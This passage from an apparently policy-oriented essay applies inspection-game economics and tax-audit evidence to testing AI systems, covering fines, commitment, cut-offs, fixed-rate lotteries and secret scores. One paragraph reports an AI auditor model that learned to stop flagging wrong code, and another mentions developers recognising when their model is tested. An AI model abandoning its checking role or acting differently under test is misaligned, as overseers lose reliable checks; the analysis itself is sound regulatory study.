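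With the original loss of 10 million, the regulator would need a test rate of 80%, four times what it can manage. The threat of a test therefore doesn't lead any firm to fix its system.

Real tests vary in thoroughness, so a regulator also chooses how much to spend on each one. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this choice for machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. The auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, and a more intensive inspection is more likely to detect non-compliance but costs more. The conflict between the two sides is otherwise much the same.

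Avenhaus applies the game to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where riding without a ticket saves the fare and risks a fine. The equilibrium inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the real figures were close to this. The model also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suspects that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away. An AI developer that can tell when a regulator is testing its model would have the same advantage.

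### Why a higher fine can leave violations unchanged

The fine does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. If the fine in the example doubles to 80 million euros, the equilibrium test rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the share of faulty systems stays at 10%. At first, the higher fine makes more firms fix their systems. The regulator's tests then find fewer faults, so it moves some of its specialists to other work. Firms notice that tests have become rarer and fix fewer of their systems, until the violation rate returns to the level at which a test is just worth its cost to the regulator.

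In this model, making tests more attractive to the regulator reduces violations. Halving the cost of a test halves the violation rate. Better detection lowers both the violation rate and the testing rate, because each test deters more and finds more.

The paradox requires a regulator that is free to test less and doesn't keep the fines. If it has a budget for 20 tests and runs all of them whatever they find, a higher fine deters firms in the ordinary way. Munich's transport association keeps its fines, so in Avenhaus's model the share of fare dodgers is the cost of an inspection divided by the fine, and a higher fine reduces it. An AI regulator that kept the 40 million fine would value each detection at 45 million instead of 5 million. The violation rate would drop from 10% to 1.1%, but the regulator would also have a strong motive to find faults that aren't there.

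Several laboratory experiments have tested the prediction about fines. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found that higher punishment reduced inspections, as predicted, but also reduced crime. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report the detailed rates, apparently from the same 196 players. In each of 30 rounds, two players could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to check on them. A thief gained 5 points per theft. A check cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it caught a thief. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, rising midway through one experiment and falling midway through the other.

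The theory predicts that players will steal half the time under either fine, because the inspectors' payoffs don't change. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds:

| | Predicted | Observed, fine raised midway | Observed, fine lowered midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
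| Inspections, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The higher fine cut thefts by roughly 20 percentage points in both experiments. Inspections also fell, but by far less than the predicted 63 points. So the inspectors responded in the direction that causes the paradox, but too weakly to cancel the fine's effect on thieves.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated players whose decisions were partly calculated and partly random, and the simulation fitted the data best when the two parts had about equal weight. They conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully strategic. That is slightly worrying for AI regulation, since a large developer with lawyers and economists may be more strategic than a student in Leipzig with a few seconds to decide. But the paradox also depends on the regulator quickly cutting its testing when violations fall, and public agencies tend to adjust their budgets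 slowly.

The other half of the theory, that inspectors' incentives determine the violation rate, did somewhat better. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave inspectors larger rewards in an experiment with 200 people. Crime fell, as predicted, but inspections rose, although in theory they should have stayed the same. Players respond to their own payoffs more than the equilibrium predicts.

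*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines with bonuses for compliance. Standard theory predicts that in their game fines will deter violations and bonuses will encourage them. The second prediction is easiest to understand when the authority pays the bonus itself, because inspecting compliant people then costs more, which gives the authority a reason to inspect less. In the experiment, fines worked, while bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. For a regulator choosing a fine, these experiments are more encouraging than the formula. They give little support to the idea that a higher fine achieves nothing, but they do give the regulator a reason to watch whether testing falls after the fine goes up.

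Checking can collapse in a similar way when one AI model audits another. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code and another to object when the code was wrong. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditing model declined to object in 99.7% of cases by the middle of training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the coding model's improvement, which left the auditor too little to gain from checking.

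That is probably only part of the explanation. At the end of the run, about 60% of the coding model's answers to new tasks were still wrong, so there were many errors to find. The penalty for an invalid objection was also twice the reward for a correct one. A regulator can have the same problem if a botched test damages its reputation more than a successful one improves it. In the inspection game, this raises c and therefore the violation rate.

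### What changes when the regulator commits

Now suppose the regulator announces its test rate at the start of the year and keeps to it whatever it finds. A firm no longer has to guess, and fixing its fault is the cheaper choice if:

G ≤ test rate × d × F

If G is 8 million euros, the test rate is 20% and tests always find the fault, F must be at least 40 million euros. At exactly 40 million the firm is indifferent, so the regulator needs to set F slightly higher to be sure. If tests find only half the faults, F must be at least 80 million.

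Without commitment, a fine of 40 million also led to a test rate of 20%, but 10 systems stayed faulty, because the regulator would have stopped testing unless some firms left their faults in place. A committed regulator keeps testing even when nearly everyone complies. The same 20 tests and a slightly higher fine are then enough to make every firm that knows about its fault fix it, so only the 4 faults that developers haven't noticed remain. Maschler found the same pattern in arms control. As von Stengel describes it, the committed inspector uses the same random schedule as an uncommitted one, but the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

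Commitment also removes the fine paradox. If the fine rises to 80 million, the regulator can halve its tests and still deter firms, or run all 20 tests and deter firms whose repairs cost up to 16 million.

Regulators cannot always impose fines this large. The AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover, so a fine of 40 million euros is possible only if turnover exceeds 1.3 billion, and a fine of 80 million only if it exceeds 2.7 billion. For a smaller developer, the cost of lost sales and repairs would have to make up the difference, or the regulator would have to test more often.

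False alarms raise the required fine further, because they penalise firms that did fix their systems. If a false alarm costs a firm as much as a real detection, deterrence depends on the difference between the probability of flagging a faulty system and the probability of flagging a sound one. For a test that finds every fault, wrongly flagging 10% of sound systems raises the required fine from 40 million to 44 million. If the test finds only half the faults, with the same rate of false alarms, the required fine is 100 million.

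The hard part is keeping the promise. In the example, the committed regulator spends 10 million euros a year on 20 tests and finds, on average, less than one fault. The tests work because firms expect them, but that will be difficult to prove when the finance ministry asks what the money is for. The cheapest policy in any single year is to announce 20 tests and run 5. *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory* (Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx, 2015) describes an experiment in which an environmental agency faced the same temptation, because it could announce frequent inspections and then secretly carry out fewer.

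Industry bodies that supervise their own members face this problem too. *Self-regulation and meta-regulation* shows that such a body may announce a stricter regime than it implements, and the paper's experiments support the prediction. The proposed remedy is for government to verify that the body carries out its announced policy, without repeating the body's inspections. An AI regulator could similarly let an audit office confirm how many live tests it ran and how it chose the systems.

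Whoever checks the regulator should count the tests it runs as well as the faults it finds. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. Two detections could come from 20 tests when 10% of systems are faulty, or from 10 tests when 20% are. The authority cannot tell these cases apart, so an agent who is not especially motivated can run fewer tests without being caught. Harsher punishment may then even weaken deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring the authority can get the agent to do.

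### Adding the file to the game

With a paper screen, a firm that knows about its fault has a third option, which is to polish its file. Call the cost of polishing K. The firm now fixes the fault only if G is no larger than the smaller of these two costs:

cost with a weak file = test rate for weak files × d × F

cost with a strong file = K + test rate for strong files × d × F

If the regulator never tests strong files, the second cost is just K. In the example, K is 6 million euros and G is 8 million, so polishing the file costs less than fixing the system. The fine F no longer affects the comparison, so even a fine of a billion euros would not persuade any of these firms to fix its system.

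A higher fine can reduce the number of faults the regulator finds. Suppose a firm loses only 7 million when the regulator finds a fault. If all 16 firms with a faulty system and a weak file leave their files alone, each has an 83% chance of a test and an expected loss of 5.8 million. Polishing the file would cost 6 million, so no firm has a reason to do it, and the regulator finds 13.3 faults on average. If the loss rises to 10 million, all 16 firms polish their files but none fixes its system, and the average falls to 2.6.

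To deter both leaving and polishing, the regulator needs a test rate of at least G / (dF) for weak files and (G − K) / (dF) for strong ones. With tests that always find the fault, the minimum rates are:

| Loss if the regulator finds the fault | Weak files | Strong files, polishing costs 6 million | Strong files, polishing costs 0.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 40 million | 20% | 5% | 18.5% |
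| 80 million | 10% | 2.5% | 9.3% |

The first row shows why the spare tests in the running example failed to deter anyone. When every firm polished, a strong file still had a 13% chance of a test, but deterrence required 20%. In the second row, a fairly small chance of a test is enough for strong files, because most of the deterrence comes from the cost of polishing. If AI makes polishing nearly free, as in the last column, the two kinds of file need almost the same test rate, and sorting them saves very few tests.

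Fines and tests of strong files therefore work only together. A higher fine reduces how often strong files need to be tested, but the fine has no effect if they are never tested.

Commitment is also harder to keep here than in the game without files. When firms write honestly, 4 of the 76 strong files in the example belong to faulty systems. Testing one of the 76 has an expected benefit of 0.26 million euros and costs 0.5 million, so a regulator that judges each test by what it is likely to find will never choose a strong file. Firms can work this out. Four more of them could polish their files before a strong file became worth testing, at which point 8 of the 80 strong files would belong to faulty systems. The regulator therefore has to promise these tests in advance, even though each one costs more than its expected benefit when firms write honestly.

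### Unknown costs and imperfect calculation

The formulas assume that G is known and the same for every firm. In practice a regulator can only guess what a repair costs, and costs will vary between firms. Suppose they are spread evenly between 4 and 12 million euros in the game without files. With a 20% test rate, a fine of 40 million gives an expected fine of 8 million, which equals the average repair cost but deters only the half of firms whose repairs cost less than that. Deterring nine tenths of firms at the same test rate would take a fine of 56 million. A regulator that bases its fine on the average repair cost will fail to deter the firms with the most expensive repairs, and some of those are likely to have the deepest faults.

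Firms also have to estimate the test rate, and they may do it badly. Players in Rauhut's experiment learned slowly even though they saw the result of every round, and an AI developer might see only one test in five years. A firm that has never met anyone whose system the regulator tested may treat a 20% risk as zero, while another may panic after a rival is fined. The regulator can help correct these misjudgments by publishing how many tests it ran, which costs almost nothing.

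People also don't switch from violation to compliance at the exact point where complying becomes cheaper. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines according to their record. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and a simple model of imperfect decision-making explained the difference. The thresholds of 40 and 80 million are therefore better read as midpoints of a gradual rise in compliance. A regulator slightly below a threshold will still deter some firms, and there will still be violations slightly above it.

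The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the firm knows about its fault. Many faults appear only after an expensive search, and at the threshold a firm gains nothing by searching. If it finds a fault, it pays 8 million to fix it, which equals the expected loss it avoids. Suppose a search costs 0.4 million and one system in five has a fault. Finding one fault then takes five searches on average, which cost 2 million, and fixing it costs another 8 million. Searching is therefore worthwhile only if the expected loss from leaving a fault is at least 10 million. At a test rate of 20%, that requires a fine of at least 50 million, even if every test finds the fault.

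## Which files should trigger a test: cut-offs, fixed rates and secret scores

In the running example, the regulator tests as many weak files as it can and gives strong files whatever tests remain. Economists call this kind of rule a *cut-off*: the auditor checks every report on one side of a line and none on the other. Tax theory has a serious argument for cut-offs, and several countries have used them. A regulator could instead test weak files at a fixed rate, so that a weak file makes a test more likely but far from certain, or keep the line secret, so that firms don't know what to aim for.

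### Why tax theory recommends a cut-off

*Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985), by the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, compared a cut-off with auditing people at random and found that a cut-off always does at least as well. If taxes and fines are lump sums, a cut-off is also the cheapest way to make people report their income truthfully.

Suppose, for example, that a tax office can audit a tenth of the population, and anyone it catches pays three times the missing tax. If it picks people at random, hiding income costs on average 30% of the tax avoided, so everyone does best to report no income. Now suppose a fifth of people earn less than 50,000 euros, and the office uses all its audits on reports below that figure. It can then audit half of those reports, so hiding income in one of them costs on average 150% of the tax avoided. Someone who earns 40,000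 therefore reports 40,000, while someone who earns 80,000 reports 50,000 and avoids tax on the other 30,000. The office misses some tax from high earners but collects far more than it would from random audits.

Sanchez and Sobel (1993), in *Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies*, found that the policy that raises the most revenue splits reports into at most three groups if taxpayers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, summarise the typical result as a single cut-off, with no audits above it and audits below it just frequent enough to keep people honest. The best cut-off depends on how incomes are distributed, how large the fine is and what an audit costs.

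This argument assumes that the office can commit to its audit rule. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a magazine article from 1986, points out that under a cut-off the only people audited are those with no incentive to lie, so the office has to keep paying for audits that bring in nothing. The article lists other doubtful assumptions in these models: that people are risk-neutral, that they have only one kind of income, and that an audit always reveals the truth.

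Using a cut-off for tax audits assumes that the money a taxpayer spends to escape an audit goes to the treasury. Tax economists hardly need to state this, because a taxpayer escapes by reporting more income and paying tax on it, but it is the most important assumption for AI. An AI developer escapes a live test by submitting a strong file. A cut-off would be an excellent rule if the only way to get a strong file were to build a safe system. But if firms can polish their files, the money goes to lawyers and technical writers, and the regulator gets nothing for the test it gave up.

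### What firms did when they knew the line

Italy is the best place to test the theory because it told each firm its cut-off. In 1998 it introduced the *Studi di settore*, or sector studies, for businesses with a turnover of up to about 5.2 million euros. A firm enters details such as its costs, staff and floor space into a free program called Gerico, which calculates how much revenue such a business should have. If the firm declares at least that much, it is exempt from audits under the scheme, although the tax agency can still audit it for other reasons.

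*Taxpayers' Choices Under Studi di Settore* (Santoro, 2008) reports that the share of firms below their benchmark fell from 51% in 1998 to 31% in 2004. For a group of 1.5 million firms, however, the average benchmark barely rose, from 125,529 euros in 1998 to 127,715 in 2001, and the state of the economy did not explain the slow growth. Firms probably understated the inputs that Gerico used. A restaurant could report fewer tables, for instance, and Gerico would then set a lower benchmark. Many tax practitioners admitted to having "played with Gerico", and until 2004 the tax agency hardly ever checked the inputs. Some of the firms that rose above their benchmark had polished their inputs without declaring any more revenue.

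Santoro and Fiorio found a large spike at the line among about 23,000 manufacturing firms in the 2005 tax year. They describe their results as descriptive, not causal. A firm below the line had only about a 4% chance of an audit, but tax consultants told clients that an audit was automatic. Some of the scheme's influence probably came from this exaggeration, and a regulator that copied the scheme but published its true test rate would lose that influence.

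Later evidence is more favourable to the cut-off. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) uses more than 26 million files from 2007 to 2016 to study an Italian reform that began in 2011. The reform gave firms above their cut-off more protection from audits and promised closer attention to those below. Italy introduced it in some sectors earlier than in others, so the researchers could compare them. Firms that had been above their cut-off moved down towards it, while firms that had been below moved up by a larger amount. Over six years, reported revenue in the affected sectors rose by about 12% on average and gross profits by 16.2%.

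Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that a published cut-off did better than a secret rule under which every firm perceives the same audit risk. An earlier version, Di Gregorio and Paradisi's *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (2022), put the gain from publishing at 6.3–7.7% of declared revenue. Both comparisons rely on a model of what firms would have done under a secret rule, since Italy never used one for this scheme. The rise in profits is harder to dismiss. It shows that firms did not simply declare more revenue and cancel it out with invented costs. Di Gregorio and Paradisi suggest that the benchmark helped to prevent this, because a firm that reports higher costs also raises the revenue Gerico predicts for it.

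Ecuador had no such safeguard. In 2011 and 2012 its tax authority wrote to almost 8,000 firms whose declared revenue was lower than the figures reported by their customers, banks and other third parties. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found that only 10–20% filed an amended return. Some never got the message, and the authority had little power to punish those that ignored it. In the rounds where the letter stated the third-party figure, 36% of amending firms raised their revenue to exactly that amount. But for every extra dollar of revenue, amending firms also reported 96 cents of extra costs. They most often added these under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify. The letters arrived after the tax year had ended, so firms could change only their paperwork.

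An AI regulator that tells a developer exactly what is missing from its file should expect something similar. The developer will supply the missing item, but the file may get weaker somewhere the regulator hasn't looked. The AI Office's structured dialogues carry this risk.

Spain, by contrast, watches firms above a cut-off more closely. A special unit with more auditors per taxpayer monitors those that report more than 6 million euros in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) show that firms cluster just below that figure. Their 2015 working paper used data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the firms that moved below the line cut their reported revenue by between 276,000 and 520,000 euros. Relative to revenue, firms just below the line reported spending more on materials and less on wages than firms just above it. This pattern fits false reporting better than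 lower production, so although some firms might really have stayed small to avoid the unit, that can't explain all of the clustering. If an AI regulator tested only models above a certain amount of training compute, developers would have a similar reason to stop just short of that amount, or to report that they had.

American companies have avoided a disclosure trigger by changing their accounts. Since 2010 the US tax authority has required large companies to list any uncertain tax position, meaning a claim the authority might reject, if they have set aside a reserve for it in their accounts. Towery (2017) found in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes* that companies responded to this admitted-risk screen by recording smaller reserves but did not claim fewer tax benefits.

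The closest parallel to a paper screen is another Italian rule. Until 2005, small businesses that kept fuller accounts were particularly unlikely to be audited. Italy abolished this privilege in 2006. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules*, followed 71,000 small businesses from 2005 to 2008 and found that the reform raised reported profits and turnover among those most likely to think it increased their audit risk. Some businesses with good accounts had apparently been using their low audit risk to declare less.

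In all these cases firms moved towards the safer side of a line they knew about. Governments gained when firms crossed it by declaring more income, as many Italian firms did after 2011, but gained little or lost when firms could cross it by rearranging their paperwork. An AI developer that polishes its file is rearranging paperwork, so the favourable results from Italy are weak support for a published cut-off in AI regulation.

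### Testing weak files at a fixed rate

A cut-off makes the difference between a weak file's and a strong file's chances of being tested as large as possible. When firms in the running example report honestly, a weak file has an 83% chance of a test and a strong file has none. The regulator can shrink this difference until polishing a file is no longer worthwhile for a firm.

Suppose it announces that it will draw a share r of the weak files for a targeted test. It then tests each of the remaining files, weak or strong, at a lottery rate x. A firm with a strong file has a test rate of x. A firm with a weak file gets a test if the draw picks it, or if the draw misses it and the lottery picks it:

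test rate for a weak file = r + (1 − r)x

Subtracting x gives the amount by which polishing lowers the chance of a test:

r + (1 − r)x − x = r(1 − x)

If tests always find the fault, polishing is a waste of money as long as

r(1 − x) × F < K

where F is the firm's loss if the regulator finds the fault, and K is the cost of polishing.

If r is one half and 24 files are weak, the regulator uses 12 tests on the draw and has 8 left for the other 88 files, so x is 9.1%. A weak file then has a 54.5% chance of a test. Polishing would reduce this to 9.1%, which is worth 4.5 million euros to a firm that stands to lose 10 million. Since polishing costs 6 million, no firm does it. This holds whatever a firm's competitors do, because polishing can't lower the chance of a test by more than 50 percentage points, which is worth 5 million.

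Firms therefore continue to file honestly. The regulator finds 8.7 of the 16 faults behind weak files and 0.4 of the 4 behind strong ones, or 9.1 in total. Under the original screen, all 16 firms polished their files and the regulator found 2.6 faults.

If firms somehow stayed honest under a cut-off, the regulator would find 13.3 faults, more than it finds with a fixed rate. Every year, once the honest files are in, it will be tempted to move its 8 lottery tests to weak files, where it could find about 4 more faults. Firms would notice and polish their files the following year, so the regulator must commit to a fixed rate just as firmly as to a cut-off.

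The fixed rate is also hard to defend in public. On average, 11 of the 24 systems with weak files would go without a test. If one of them then hurt somebody, the regulator would have to explain why it had read a bad file and then chose by lot whether to test the system. It could truthfully say that under a stricter rule the firm would probably have submitted a better file for the same system, but this would not go over well at a parliamentary hearing. The regulator can limit the problem by applying the fixed rate only to what it learns from files. If it gets a credible complaint or learns of a serious incident, it should be free to test the system immediately.

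At a loss of 10 million, firms file honestly under the fixed rate but don't repair their faults, because a repair costs 8 million and leaving the fault in place costs 5.5 million on average. At 15 million, leaving the fault costs 8.2 million and polishing costs 7.4 million including the remaining risk, so a firm that expects the others to file honestly will polish. At 40 million, leaving the fault costs 21.8 million and polishing costs 9.6 million, so the firm pays for the repair. Moderately higher fines can therefore bring back polishing before they lead to repairs, and a regulator that raises its fines has to recalculate r.

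The other number to watch is the cost of polishing. At 6 million, r could go as high as 64% before polishing paid. The limit falls as polishing gets cheaper, and the regulator has to move tests from weak files to the lottery. With a loss of 10 million, 20 tests and honest files, the limits are:

| Cost of polishing | Highest r | Lottery rate for the remaining files | Faults found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
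| 6 million | 64% | 5.6% | 10.7 |
| 4 million | 45% | 10.4% | 8.5 |
| 2 million | 24% | 15.2% | 6.2 |
| 0.6 million | 7% | 18.6% | 4.7 |
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 4.0 |

For each million euros that polishing costs, the regulator can find about 1.1 more faults. If polishing costs nothing, the rule selects files for testing purely at random.

Nobody knows exactly what polishing costs, but the fees consultants charge to prepare a file would be a reasonable starting point. It makes sense to leave a margin for error. An r of one half still works if polishing costs 4.6 million instead of 6 million.

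If the estimate is badly wrong, a fixed rate does less damage than a cut-off. Suppose AI cuts the cost of polishing to 0.6 million and the regulator keeps r at one half. All 16 firms polish, and only 8 files stay weak, all of them for sound systems. The regulator uses 4 tests on those, spreads the other 16 over 96 files, and finds 3.3 faults. That is fewer than a lottery would find but more than the 2.6 found under the cut-off.

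The regulator can also run out of tests if it calls too many files weak. If more than 40 of the 100 files are weak, 20 tests are not enough to test half of them. The regulator must then lower r or narrow its definition of a weak file, and it should do so before firms submit their files.

### Keeping the score secret

Many tax authorities use a cut-off without saying where it is. In the United States, a computer gives each tax return a score, called the DIF, that predicts how much an audit would change the tax due. The tax authority derived the formula from random audits and, as Caltech reported in 1986, guarded it closely. Taxpayers know the score exists but not what goes into it.

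Secrecy makes polishing less reliable because a firm may improve the wrong part of its file. Suppose polishing has a probability q of turning a weak file into a strong one. The firm pays K whether or not it works, so each success costs K/q on average. Under the original cut-off, when polishing costs 6 million, firms would stop polishing if it worked less than about 70% of the time. A secret score might make polishing that unreliable. If polishing costs 0.6 million, it would have to work less than 7% of the time, which is much less plausible because a firm that can polish so cheaply can afford to polish the whole file without knowing which parts count.

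Uncertainty doesn't necessarily make firms more honest, either. In the first round of letters in Ecuador, the tax authority told firms that their revenue was too low but not by how much. Firms that amended their returns corrected only 36 cents of each missing dollar, compared with 93 cents in the rounds that gave the figure. The rounds covered different firms and tax years, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Still, the firms in the first round seem to have guessed how much they could keep hiding.

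A regulator can combine a secret score with a fixed rate. If polishing costs 2 million and works half the time, the effective price is 4 million. According to the table, the regulator could then raise r from 24% to 45% and find 8.5 faults instead of 6.2. But if every firm learns the formula, all 16 polish and the regulator finds only 3.4 faults, and it has to change the formula to recover. On these numbers, relying on secrecy to raise the rate is better only if the chance of a leak is below about 44%.

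A secret score can leak even if no employee discloses it. A firm learns something from each test about what the regulator is looking for, and a consultancy with many clients can compare their files to see which ones led to a test. Santoro and Fiorio note that many American tax professionals claim to have recognised the main features of the DIF. An AI regulator overseeing only 100 systems would give outsiders fewer cases to learn from than a tax office does, but a few large developers and their advisers would see many of those cases. A small developer might see none, and so would be the last to learn how the score works.

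The stronger objection to secrecy concerns accountability. A regulator with a secret score could target a firm that criticised the government or spare one that has friends there, and nobody outside would be able to tell. The regulator also can't make a credible commitment if nobody knows what it has committed to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for an American federal agency that advises on government procedure, Karanicolas (2024) recommends that agencies lean towards transparency. They should withhold information about enforcement only if publishing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and the harm would outweigh the public interest. That standard might justify withholding the exact weights in a score, but almost certainly not the test rates, the legal basis or the list of people who have seen the rules.

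### The unpublished White House framework

The United States has taken secrecy much further for AI than it has for taxes. The White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models by its deadline of 1 August 2026. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

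Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government gave the group 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed very little.

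On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for four of the defendants, withheld all 30 records they had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one of them is the seven-page framework. The office claimed exemptions for the framework that cover classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

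Some of this secrecy may be justified. A document that describes how to test a model for cyberattack skills could help an attacker, and the government may have classified the framework for that reason. But outsiders can't tell whether the framework contains such instructions. They also can't tell whether it is a paper screen, because they don't know whether a developer's documents influence which models are tested.

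This secrecy is close to useless for preventing strategic documentation. A secret score works only if the firms under inspection don't know it, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The companies with the most money for polishing their files therefore know what to aim for, but their smaller competitors don't, and neither do the outside researchers who might notice that a file and a model don't match. A coalition from both left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

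A regulator that wants some secrecy can limit it to the part that firms would exploit. It could publish r, x and the general grounds for calling a file weak, but keep the exact weights secret for the year. Before any files arrive, it would deposit the weights with an audit office, which could later confirm that the regulator had used them. At the end of the year it would publish the weights and switch to new ones. A leak would then help firms for a few months at most, and a developer that suspected unfair treatment could check its own score.

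## How many tests to assign by lottery

Under the fixed-rate rule, the regulator in the running example tests only half of the weak files. This uses 12 of its 20 tests, and the regulator assigns the remaining 8 by lottery. Whether 8 is a sensible number depends on what the regulator wants from the lottery.

One purpose of the lottery is to put strong files at risk of a test, so the test rate matters. If a detected fault costs a firm 40 million euros, strong files need a test rate of 5% to make repairing a fault as cheap as polishing the file. The targeted tests leave 88 files untested, so 5 lottery tests a year are enough.

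Another purpose is to estimate how common faults are, and for this the number of tests matters much more than the share of files tested. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, put the American tax authority's random audits at about 15,000 a year, or roughly one return in 10,000. That risk is too small to deter anyone, but 15,000 audits make an excellent sample. If an AI regulator draws 8 files out of 88, each firm faces a 9% risk, which it will notice, but 8 results are too few for a reliable estimate of the whole market.

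Lottery tests can also correct how the regulator targets its other tests. A regulator that tests only systems with weak files learns which of those files were false alarms, but not which strong files it should have distrusted. Suppose one consultancy's files always look complete, but the systems they describe are often faulty. The regulator can discover this only by testing systems with strong files, ideally files of many different kinds.

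### What a few dozen tests can show

Suppose 40 lottery tests find 3 faults. The best estimate of the fault rate is 7.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 20%. If the true rate were at the lower end, only 2.5% of such samples would have 3 or more faults, and at the upper end, 3 or fewer would be equally rare. So the regulator can't tell whether one system in 50 is faulty or one in five. At 8 lottery tests a year, it would need five years to run 40 tests, and most of the systems would have changed by then.

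Even if 60 tests find no fault, the true fault rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate the chance of 60 clean results is 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate after n clean tests is roughly 3/n. It falls to about 14% after 20 clean tests, 7% after 40 and 5% after 60, so the regulator learns less from each batch of 20 than from the one before.

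Governments sometimes ask for far more precision. Under American guidelines from 2018, which Henderson and colleagues cite, agencies had to estimate their rate of improper payments to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a fault rate of 7.5%, that precision takes about 300 tests in a large population. With only 100 systems it takes about 75, so the regulator might as well test them all. Later guidelines gave agencies more discretion.

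These calculations assume that each test provides independent information, which is doubtful for AI. The 100 systems might all run on the same ten models. If the faults are in the models, 60 clean tests provide little more information than 10, and the upper limit is about 26% instead of 5%. The calculations also count only the faults that a test can detect. If a test detects a fault half the time, a measured rate of 7.5% means a true rate of 15%.

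A small lottery can still detect whether firms have started polishing on a large scale. In an honest year, the regulator tests about 7 systems with strong files and finds 0.4 faults among them on average. If all 16 firms with a faulty system and a weak file polish the file, only 8 weak files remain, so the fixed-rate rule moves more tests to the lottery. About 15 of the lottery tests then fall on systems with strong files, and they find 3.3 faults on average. The regulator would find two or more faults behind strong files in about one honest year in 25, but in nearly nine out of ten years in which all 16 firms polish. The drop from 24 weak files to 8 would not be enough to show polishing, because firms could also have fixed their systems and updated their files.

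### Random inspections in Gujarat

An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat is a warning against assigning too many tests by lottery. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, which doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, but its inspectors still chose which plants to visit the rest of the time.

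The extra visits had very little effect. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that the share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose by 3.7 percentage points, from 61%, an increase that was only weakly significant. The shares below twice the limit and below five times the limit didn't change detectably. The plants that responded had probably been just above the limit, while the heavy polluters carried on as before.

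Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the poor targeting of the random visits, which found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose. Inspectors visited half of the plants less than once a year, but could visit those the regulator expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' model, a visit the regulator assigns reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

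Weak enforcement probably contributed too. After an inspection, officials could warn the plant, order it to close, inspect it again or leave it alone, and the supplement shows that they left it alone in 83% of the rounds. They didn't know which inspection reports came from the experiment, so they can't have treated the extra visits less seriously. Doubling the test rate does little if firms usually lose nothing when the regulator finds a problem.

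The three-to-one ratio is close to the one in the running example. When firms write honestly, testing a system with a weak file finds a fault 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a system drawn from all 100. But the inspectors in Gujarat knew things that weren't in their files. At the end of the experiment, the researchers took their own pollution readings and kept them from the regulator. Over the next year, control plants averaged 1.4 visits, and got about 0.17 more for each step up a rough scale of pollution. The estimate is imprecise, but it stayed the same when Duflo and colleagues took account of the regulator's own recent readings. The inspectors may have heard complaints or seen the emissions themselves.

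This makes the Gujarat evidence a good argument for targeting tests by complaints, incidents and inspectors' suspicions, since a plant can't easily disguise what its neighbours see and smell. It is a much weaker argument for targeting by file. If the 16 firms in the running example polish their files, testing a system because its file looks weak finds nothing, and a random test is the better choice.

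The regulator's information was still poor, and the supplement uses a simulation of 900 plants to show how this affects the best way to target visits. When the simulated regulator knows little, it does better to concentrate its visits on the few plants with the most alarming signals, and to spread them out only as its information improves. But the simulated plants could not change their signals. When firms write the signal themselves, concentrating tests on the worst files gives firms the strongest reason to make their files look better.

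### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

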